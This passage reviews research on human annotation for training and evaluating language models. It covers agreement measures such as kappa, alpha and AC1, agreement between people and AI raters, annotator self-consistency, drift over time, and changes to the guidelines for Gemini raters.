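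Nearly every part of this design removed some pressure that a consensus meeting can create. Pseudonyms and written messages reduced the influence of rank and tone of voice. Private votes let workers listen to a forceful colleague and still disagree. Pay did not depend on reaching agreement, and workers with few disputed cases got extra texts to label, so nobody could save time by guessing the popular answer at the start. Some pressure remained because a lone dissenter still faced two opponents.

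The procedure did not resolve every dispute. Whether a group could settle a case depended on the task, how much its members had disagreed at first and why, and how much and how well they discussed it. Schaekermann and colleagues also found, as earlier studies had, that discussion can make answers more accurate. They argue that discussion should not always end in consensus, because disagreement is itself informative.

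Other research gives further reasons for caution about forced agreement. In one study, jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their assessments more often and reported higher confidence in the result. In another, people who saw where they disagreed moved closer together for reasons ranging from persuasion to appeasement. If two annotators leave a consensus meeting confident in their agreement, their confidence is therefore weak evidence that either persuaded the other.

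Workers in Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment also recorded why they thought they disagreed, choosing from causes such as a fuzzy definition, missing context or personal taste. Their answers help a client decide whether to redraft the guideline, supply more context or leave the label split, but this information is lost if a reviewer only chooses one of the competing labels.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) extends this idea with a system that selects cases where uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement between people, and asks participants to discuss their criteria. They then write a guideline for resolving similar disputes in future, rather than a verdict on the case. Like a ruling in a chat room, the guideline can bind annotators who took no part in the discussion, but they can read and challenge it before a reviewer holds them to it.

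## How far annotators agree with one another

To interpret an agreement rate, readers need to know how annotators produced the labels as well as how researchers calculated the rate, because a consensus meeting can raise agreement without changing anyone's mind.

### Raw agreement, luck and shared habits

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Two people who choose between replies by tossing coins will agree on half the pairs, so 60% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

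κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the rate at which two annotators would agree by chance if each used the labels as often as before but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the left-hand reply half the time, pₑ is 50% and kappa is 0.46.

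Kappa does not remove the effect of a shared habit. Suppose two annotators ignore what the replies say, and each independently picks the longer one 80% of the time. Both pick the longer reply on 64% of pairs and both pick the shorter on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If the project randomises which reply appears on the left, each annotator picks the left-hand reply half the time and pₑ is 50%. Then

κ = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

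Kappa stays well above zero because pₑ depends only on how often each annotator chose left and right, and those rates don't show whether the annotator favoured longer responses. The peer-prediction scheme that penalised chance agreement had the same weakness. Recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead would give a pₑ of 68% and a kappa of zero, but that works only for a habit the researcher already suspects.

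Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. Researchers use alpha when more than two people rate each item, when some ratings are missing, or when the labels form a scale on which 1 is further from 5 than from 2. Weighted kappa also works for scales, and Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters.

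Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, its pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items to which annotators give one of the labels. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark for language models, uses AC1 to avoid the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite high raw agreement because nearly all items fall into one category. If two annotators check 100 replies for dangerous advice and each flags five, with no overlap, they agree on 90 replies, yet kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is high because they agree about most replies, but kappa is more useful to a developer who needs to find the dangerous ones. AC2 extends AC1 to rating scales.

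### Agreement among annotators

OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the summarisation project (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) and about 73% for InstructGPT. Both rates come from the small part of the data that more than one person labelled. In the summarisation project, 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

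A model trained on these labels can exceed the 71.4% accuracy that the paper treats as a practical upper limit. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match all three experts on 57.8% of pairs and two of the three on the rest, or 86% of individual labels. Two people agree with each other less often because both have quirks, whereas a model can learn what people tend to have in common.

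Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Annotators who judge the two separately do not have to decide how much each should count. In *Athena* (2024), a study of AI agents, three annotators instead agreed more on safety (average kappa 0.76) than on helpfulness (0.44). The paper attributes the lower agreement on helpfulness to the lack of a common definition.

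Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports agreement among people who were evaluating finished models rather than producing training labels. Three raters judged each comparison on a seven-point helpfulness scale, and their agreement, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lowest when the two models won about equally often.

### The same items in two formats

Developers often ask annotators to compare replies instead of scoring them because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Thirty-three graduate students labelled the same items in two formats at different times. In one, they scored single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two replies and marked the difference as small or large,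 or chose neither. Two students labelled each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

To compare the formats, the researchers inferred each student's preference from which reply they had scored higher. Students agreed exactly on these indirect preferences 54% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.38. When they compared replies directly, the figures were 59% and 0.40, so direct comparison had no clear advantage. A student's own preferences in the two formats matched exactly only 60% of the time, so the format still affected the labels.

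Students also disagreed about different items in each format, with only about a quarter of the most disputed items in one format among the most disputed in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. They may be right, but two labels are a poor guide to how divisive an item is, because two people will agree half the time even on an item that splits people evenly.

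The researchers then removed the items with the largest disagreements, about a tenth of the data. Weighted kappa for the comparisons, including the size of the difference, rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are high quality, but removing the worst disagreements would raise kappa even if the students had labelled at random.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

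Professional training does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists discussed the rubric and practised together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

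The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.40 is poor agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 overall, far below the usual minimum of 0.67 for drawing conclusions.

The low ICC may partly be due to the replies being much alike, since ICC falls when raters have few real differences to detect. On average, a rating was only about half a point from the mean of the three ratings. Disagreement was 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on replies about ADHD.

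On the factor covering boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.20. Alpha can be negative when raters use different parts of the scale, even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, alpha is close to −1. Something similar happened here. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy, and gave scores of 3 to 5.

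Jafari and colleagues regard these as legitimate clinical philosophies that averaging cannot reconcile. If the rubric had specified whether a reply needed an explicit reminder, the scores would probably have been closer, but someone would still have had to choose that rule. A consistent difference in strictness matters less for preference labels, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same reply as the better of two. The study shows that trained experts can disagree this much, but it had only three raters, so it can't show how much psychiatrists usually disagree.

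### Agreement with researchers and trained staff

When researchers label the same items as annotators, the agreement rate measures how well the annotators reproduce the researchers' judgement. In OpenAI's summarisation project, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time across the training data, about as often as they agreed with each other. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which Anthropic called poor.

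Later writers sometimes confuse agreement among annotators with agreement between annotators and researchers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the 63% as agreement among Anthropic's annotators and write that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other 76% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' screening test measured agreement with the researchers, and the agreement they reported among annotators was 72.6%.

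Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of replies. One group was highly educated internal staff with several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most of the remaining cases one group called a tie and the other did not.

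### Agreement with AI raters

Yan and colleagues also had an AI rater, based mainly on GPT-4, label 85 pairs, chosen mostly because the trained staff and the public had disagreed about them. The AI rater matched the staff on 64% of these pairs and the public on 44%. Yan and colleagues present the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between the two human groups, but the AI rater was labeling harder pairs.

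In other studies, AI raters agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *Athena*, GPT-4 Turbo's average kappa with the annotators was 0.74 on safety and 0.38 on helpfulness, slightly below the annotators' agreement with each other. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), participants and a model rated conversations with a chatbot. Agreement, measured by AC2, averaged 0.72 among the participants and 0.79 between the model and the participants' combined scores. Agreeing with a combined score is easier because combining ratings cancels some individual quirks.

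*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by also comparing each person with the average of the others. Its 468 crowd workers judged how well 900 replies supported the user's agency. OpenAI's o3 model had an alpha of 0.58 with the average human score, while individual workers averaged 0.32 against the rest. The model therefore predicted average opinion better than a typical worker did, but a worker with a well-founded minority view would score badly on this test.

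Models can also agree with each other more than with people. Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the preferences of several small models from how predictable the two replies were to each model. Weighted kappa between pairs of models was mostly above 0.8, but their agreement with the students was moderate. The largest model had eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems.

How often people and models agree when grading by rubric depends heavily on whether they use the same rubric. For *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one person applied existing rubrics to 100 responses without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The person and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9% of the criteria, counted by weight, and preferred the same response in 48 of 50 pairs. The researchers included only pairs in which GPT-4o had given the two responses different total scores,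 which probably made it easier to agree on the preferred response.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people graded open-ended business cases with rubrics they had written independently. Two people's scores were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time, and a person's score was within ten points of the automated score 40% of the time. On one case, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Rubric quality also matters. In *RubricBench* (2026), people's accuracy on preference labels fell to 61.0% when they had to use rubrics written by Gemini instead of by people.

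### The published figures

Some of the highest figures come from annotators who had already talked to each other. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 93.7% agreement among three annotators on whether a reply agreed with the user inappropriately. The annotators had discussed conflicting cases before finalising their labels, and the paper states that the figure does not measure independent reliability. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) report an alpha of 0.85 among five researchers who classified the human values in 200 items from Anthropic's data. The researchers worked independently after several rounds of discussion and practice, and they applied a codebook of values instead of choosing between replies.

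| Who is compared | Task | Result | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | Comparing summaries | 72% raw | *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 |
| Screened annotators | Ranking replies | 72.6% raw | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Unscreened annotators | Ranking replies | 77.3% raw | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Three raters per item | Comparing models' helpfulness | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 | *Llama 2*, 2023 |
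| Crowd workers | Comparing replies | 69.0% on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety, 61.7% overall | *Safe RLHF*, 2023 |
| Three annotators | Judging an agent's actions | Kappa 0.76 on safety, 0.44 on helpfulness | *Athena*, 2024 |
| Five researchers, after discussion | Classifying values | Alpha 0.85 | Obi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Graduate students | Comparing replies, ties allowed | 59% raw, weighted kappa 0.40 | Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 |
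| Crowd workers, each with the others' average | Judging support for agency | Alpha 0.32 | *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 |
| Three psychiatrists | Rating mental health replies | ICC 0.27, alpha 0.15 | Jafari and colleagues, 2026 |
| Experts | Comparing research reports | 71.4% raw, kappa 0.43 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026 |
| Graders with their own rubrics | Scoring business cases | 46.7% within ten points | *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, 2026 |
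| Study participants | Rating conversations | AC2 0.52 to 0.87 | *Clarify User Expertise*, 2026 |
| Three annotators, after discussion | Labelling inappropriate agreement | 93.7% raw | *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026 |
| Annotators and researchers | Comparing summaries | 73% raw overall, 77% on one subset | *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 |
| Crowd workers and researchers | Comparing replies | About 63% raw | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 |
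| Public and trained staff | Comparing replies, ties allowed | 70% raw | Yan and colleagues, 2024 |
| People and GPT-4 Turbo | Judging an agent's actions | Kappa 0.74 on safety, 0.38 on helpfulness | *Athena*, 2024 |
| Average person and o3 | Judging support for agency | Alpha 0.58 | *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 |
| Combined human scores and a model | Rating conversations | AC2 0.74 to 0.85 | *Clarify User Expertise*, 2026 |
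| One person and GPT-4o | Applying rubric criteria | 90.9% by weight | *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026 |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Even two raw percentages for the same kind of task may not be comparable, because projects treat ties differently. Annotators who must choose one of two replies would agree by chance about 50% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could also choose neither, and given how often they used each option, they would agree by chance about 36% of the time. They agreed exactly 59% of the time, or 81% if a tie counts as agreeing with any answer. When OpenAI's summarisation project measured agreement between annotators and researchers, it excluded comparisons on which either was indifferent. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences from its dataset.

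The difficulty of the items matters at least as much. In the summarisation project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, and the easiest were between a model's summary and a person's. InstructGPT's annotators ranked replies, which may have raised their agreement rates, since a ranking of nine replies includes many pairs that are far apart in quality. The psychiatrists' disagreement also varied with which model wrote the reply, so a rate measured on one model's output may not hold for another's.

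Hiring can also affect agreement. OpenAI's screening of labelers for InstructGPT should have raised agreement, although the unscreened group agreed more often. Anthropic judged workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were and did not select them for agreement, so its lower figure is not a sign that they were careless.

Many developers don't publish agreement rates. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Developers have more reason to publish high rates than low ones, so the published rates probably overstate typical agreement by an unknown amount.

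### How many raters an item needs

Developers can make labels more reliable by asking several people to label each item. In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

Adding raters helps little when opinion is closely divided. If 60% of people prefer reply A, a single rater will choose B 40% of the time, a majority of three will choose it 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven 25% of the time.

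*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google research on how to divide a budget between items and raters. The researchers built a simulator from datasets of subjective judgements, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The simulator compares two models that differ in performance, using human labels as the standard. The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the raters per item from 1 to 500 to find which combinations reliably detected the difference.

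The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the test checked whether a model matches the majority's answer, but adding raters was more effective when it checked whether the model reflects the range of opinion. With three raters, the share who call a comment toxic can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to distinguish an item that 60% of people would call toxic from one that 75% would. About 1,000 labels could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters, while more labels could still give unreliable results if divided badly.

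These results concern model evaluation, on datasets that cover toxicity, offensiveness and similar judgements. They do not imply that every training comparison needs ten annotators, since a reward model learns from many comparisons at once. Adding annotators also makes any habit they share show up more strongly in the majority label. If eleven annotators each independently pick the longer reply 80% of the time, the majority will favour the longer reply on about 99% of pairs.

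## How judgements change over time

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier labels. Someone who marks an answer as harmful in March may pass the same answer in June, and a project's share of "harmful" labels can rise or fall over months. Strictly, drift is a change over time in the standard that annotators apply to comparable items, though people often use the word for any such change in labels. At least five other things can be mistaken for drift.

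An annotator may label close calls differently from one time to the next, with no trend. New annotators' judgements also change as they get to know the data. Pradhan and colleagues cite research showing that annotators interpret the same guideline differently as work progresses, and mention "burn-in" periods that help people through this early phase. An experienced annotator's standard can shift gradually too, for instance if reading hundreds of violent texts makes a mild threat seem ordinary, or if stress affects judgement. Sometimes the client revises the guideline, and annotators' labels should then change. Labels can also change because a project hires new annotators, who may not adopt the old team's norms, or because it starts sending annotators different prompts.

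The right response depends on the cause. Retraining can help annotators whose standard has slipped, but it won't help if "harmful" labels became more common because users began asking more dangerous questions.

### Repeating the same items

Suppose annotators labelled 30% of items harmful in January and 40% in June. To find out why, a project can mix a representative sample of January's items into June's work without telling annotators which ones they are. These repeats are known as anchor items. If annotators now label 36% of them harmful, the change divides into two parts:

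40 − 30 = (36 − 30) + (40 − 36)

Six points come from a changed standard, because the items are the same and only the labels differ. The other four come from the new items, which annotators label "harmful" more often than January's items under the same June standard.

Wavering alone could produce a small rise. Suppose the rate among 100 anchor items rises from 30% to 36% because ten labels changed to "harmful" and four changed away from it. If annotators were only wavering, changes in both directions would be about equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. With 1,000 anchor items and the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 40, which wavering alone would be very unlikely to produce. The sample also has to be representative. If a manager repeats only items that annotators once labelled harmful, wavering can only lower the rate,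 and the team will seem to have become more lenient.

Knowing who changed their labels, and when, helps to explain the six points.

| Cause | What the anchor items would show |
|---|---|
| Wavering | Labels change about equally in both directions, and the rate hardly moves |
| Early learning | Labels change in each annotator's first weeks, whenever that person started, and then settle |
| Gradual change of standard | Experienced annotators keep moving in one direction |
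| Revised guideline | Labels change abruptly after the revision, mainly on items it covers |
| New annotators | Newcomers' labels differ, while those who stayed keep to their old ones |
| New items | The rate on anchor items stays the same while the overall rate moves |

Several causes can change an annotator's judgements at once. Annotators who remember an item may repeat their old label, which hides a change in their judgement. Anchor items also can't show whether the old or new standard is better. An annotator who goes from flagging 30% of items to flagging 36% may have become too strict or may have learned to recognise risks, and only comparison with trusted answers can show which.

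### How often people repeat their own labels

Researchers rarely measure self-consistency, which is how often an annotator gives an item the same label when labelling it again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers in natural language processing and found that few reported it. In the paper's experiments, annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

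A rate like that limits how often different people can agree. If two annotators have the same tendencies on every item and waver independently, they match each other only as often as each matches themselves, so a self-consistency of 75% would give an agreement of 75%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In principle, wavering could account for nearly all of their disagreement or very little of it, and nobody can tell which without repeated labels from the same people.

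Researchers who evaluate search engines have long faced this problem because they rely on assessors to judge whether a document is relevant to a search request. Earlier work had shown that assessors sometimes contradict themselves, and Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin investigated their consistency in *Relatively Relevant*. The same researchers analysed assessors' errors across a wide range of existing collections in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011). Pradhan and colleagues cite a later study by Scholer, among others, for the finding that interpretations change during the work. If this also happens with preference labels, the early and late parts of a dataset may follow different standards even though every annotator was careful.

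Knowing a task well does not guarantee consistency. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The expert labelled each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth, but the kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. However, the functions had names but no definitions, which left a great deal to interpretation each time.

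Many of the changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert tended to go through much the same functions in each reading but start them one step earlier or later. Three families of language models, which repeated the task almost immediately, assigned functions more consistently, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets suggests that a supposedly human annotation whose labels are as stable as its boundaries may come from a model. One expert is too few to support such a test, but the idea is a useful caution for projects that reward annotators for never changing their minds.

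### Drift in a study of irritating prose

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) shows how researchers can check for drift. The study was about whether readers find the phrase "rather than" annoying in research papers. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase, in two batches on different days, without knowing whether each came from a 2019 or a 2026 paper. In each batch, 40 items from early in the sequence reappeared later under new identifiers.

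The first annotator gave 76% of the 80 repeats the same label as before, and the second did so for 84%. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. The annotators seem to have wavered between labels, with little sign that their standards changed within a batch.

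The second annotator found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, although the rate was flat within each batch. The first annotator's rate for 2026 papers barely changed, from 11.5% to 11.6%. But that annotator found none of the uses from 2019 papers annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second, and reported that reading so many examples had made them better at noticing annoying uses.

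The hidden repeats can't explain the second annotator's jump, because each item reappeared within its own batch. To explain it, Zamaraeva and colleagues would have had to include some first-batch items in the second batch. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before labelling the second, which may have changed what they noticed. The evidence for an upward trend across the second annotator's whole sequence is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

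The researchers also used self-consistency to interpret disagreement between the two annotators. The first labelled 91 uses as annoying and the second 66, with only 19 in common. Each annotator was far more consistent with themselves about what was annoying than with the other, so they disagreed more because their tastes differed than because their own judgements wavered.

Two precautions in this study would suit preference labelling. The researchers shuffled old and new papers together, so that any drift would affect both and distort the comparison between them less. A developer who collects all the ratings of one model in January and all the ratings of its successor in June lacks this protection. The researchers also kept some 2019 papers in the second batch, because earlier work had found that the share of items belonging to a category can change how readily people apply it. The same effect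 complicates the anchor-item calculation. If June's prompts are more dangerous than January's, they may change how annotators judge the anchor items and so cause some of the six points attributed to a changed standard.

### Answers without a settled preference

The anchor-item method assumes that annotators have a standard that could change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators may not have one on many value-laden questions. The paper draws on survey research and psychology to separate three problems.

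A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. A constructed preference, which a person forms only when asked, reflects something about that person but may change with the wording. Annotators also interpret the same criterion differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating items can't reveal these differences, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent.

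Ghafouri and colleagues object that standard models treat an annotator with a weak preference in the same way as one who has no preference, or whose choice depends on irrelevant wording. They accept that many comparisons, especially between clearly better and worse answers, probably reflect stable preferences, and that some inconsistency is useful to a reward model. For example, an annotator who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent.

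In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies, researchers found 44 cases where one person had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then judged why the scores differed.

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
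| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

These counts do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed. The classification also depends heavily on the subject of the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that inattention or confusion about the scale could produce the same scores. They matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but did not list the earlier conversation as matched. Someone who rates the reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" may be thinking about the earlier advice.

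The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear. In the main analysis, the same person's ratings of two similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In an appendix check that used the same similarity threshold, they differed by that much in 55% of almost 44,000 pairs. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### Similar prompts are not identical prompts

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, about 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

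| Pair | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The second and third pairs had similar rates of large differences. In the app pair, individual differences nearly cancelled out, so the average of many annotators would hardly depend on the wording. In the reactor pair, however, one wording raised the average by 15 points, and hiring more annotators would not remove that effect.

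These differences are inconsistencies only if the prompts are equivalent. One app prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" and contains no such assurance. An annotator could reasonably rate the second as more harmful. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and similar prompts can't test consistency as cleanly as identical ones would.

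For the other four pairs, the researchers decided which prompt was worse. In 8% of cases, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the worse one. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. Those two ratings are harder to defend as a difference in interpretation, though the annotator may have misread the scale.

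### The prompts whose majority label flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. If so, the choice of annotators could change many safety labels. However, "inconsistent" has a special meaning in this analysis. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated

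inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random

The value is near 1 when knowing a prompt's theme does not help to predict the person's rating, and low when the person rates prompts on the same theme alike. It does not measure whether the person would give the same prompt the same rating twice. Someone who rates every privacy prompt 90 and every finance prompt 10 scores zero, the best possible result. Someone who sensibly rates a question about privacy law differently from a request to stalk a neighbour scores higher and may be removed.

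The annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average, so keeping only their ratings makes borderline prompts more likely to be labelled harmful. To measure the effect on majorities, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when annotators were drawn only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

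The analysis shows that a small panel's verdict can depend on who is in it. It does not establish that the removed labels were worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Personal characteristics such as age, education and politics explained little of the variation, so a developer could not easily have screened out the less consistent people in advance.

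### When the client changes the rules

Annotators' labels can also change because their instructions change. *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) describes such a case at GlobalLogic, one of the contractors that supply raters for Google's Gemini. Rachael Sawyer, who had worked there since March 2024, said responses that were unacceptable one year became "perfectly permissible" the next. She said the model could not use racial slurs at all until February 2025, after which it could repeat a slur the user had written but not introduce one.

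The Guardian saw a GlobalLogic guideline from April 2025 that supports much of this account. It essentially said that repeating hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies was not a safety violation as long as the model had not generated the content. Google replied that its AI policies on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 the company had added a clause to its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI that allows exceptions where substantial public benefits, as in art or education, outweigh the harm.

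Google's denial and Sawyer's account could both be accurate, because a company can change how raters apply its general policy without changing the policy itself. The rating rule matters more than the policy when comparing labels. A rater who marked a repeated slur as a violation in January and passed an identical response in May would look inconsistent, but would have followed the rules both times. Anyone analysing the labels therefore needs to know which version of the guideline was in force. The client also has to update gold items when the rule changes, or raters will lose points for following the new one.

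The revised rule leaves new cases for raters to decide. If a user asks for a summary of a racist speech, the model might quote a slur from the speech or paraphrase it in equally offensive terms. A rater has to judge whether, in paraphrasing, the model is repeating the user's material or generating something new. Bansal adds that raters may lack the context needed to tell whether a response serves an educational or artistic purpose. Another GlobalLogic rater said that guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently.

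The work and the workforce at GlobalLogic also changed around the same time. In December 2024, Google told contractors that raters could no longer skip Gemini prompts because they lacked expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and note the gap in their knowledge. Non-specialists therefore rated more specialist questions, which could change the quality of labels even if no rater's standards changed. GlobalLogic had expanded its team of more highly paid "super raters" from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000, but workers said that layoffs from the start of 2025 had cut the total number of raters to about 1,500. If the share of responses marked unsafe fell that spring, no one could tell from the overall figures alone how much was due to the new rule, the harder questions or the departures.

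### The missing long-run data

There are almost no public data on long-run drift in RLHF workforces. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, variations in wording or timing information that such an analysis needs. Even their study can't follow a change of standard over months, because it compares pairs of ratings without tracing which way each person's judgement moved. Evidence that annotators' standards drift therefore comes mainly from other kinds of labelling, and applying it to RLHF is an inference.

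Some companies may well have data on how their annotators' standards change over time. Crowd platforms already repeat items, but they use the results to score individual annotators and do not publish them as a record of changes across the workforce.

Such data can be inexpensive to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot very erratic annotators but too few to rank the rest. An annotator whose true self-consistency is 80% would score between 70% and 90% on 20 repeats about five times in six. With 100 annotators, though, 20 repeats each would give 2,000 relabelled items, easily enough to detect a six-point shift in the team's standard if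 the repeats were several months apart.

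## Whether agreement shows that labels are right

Annotators could agree with each other, keep the same standard for years and still be wrong. Social scientists who design tests and surveys therefore distinguish between reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it, and validity, which is whether it captures what it should. Agreement and self-consistency are evidence of reliability. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams rely mainly on agreement to judge quality, although several interviewees knew that it doesn't establish correctness.

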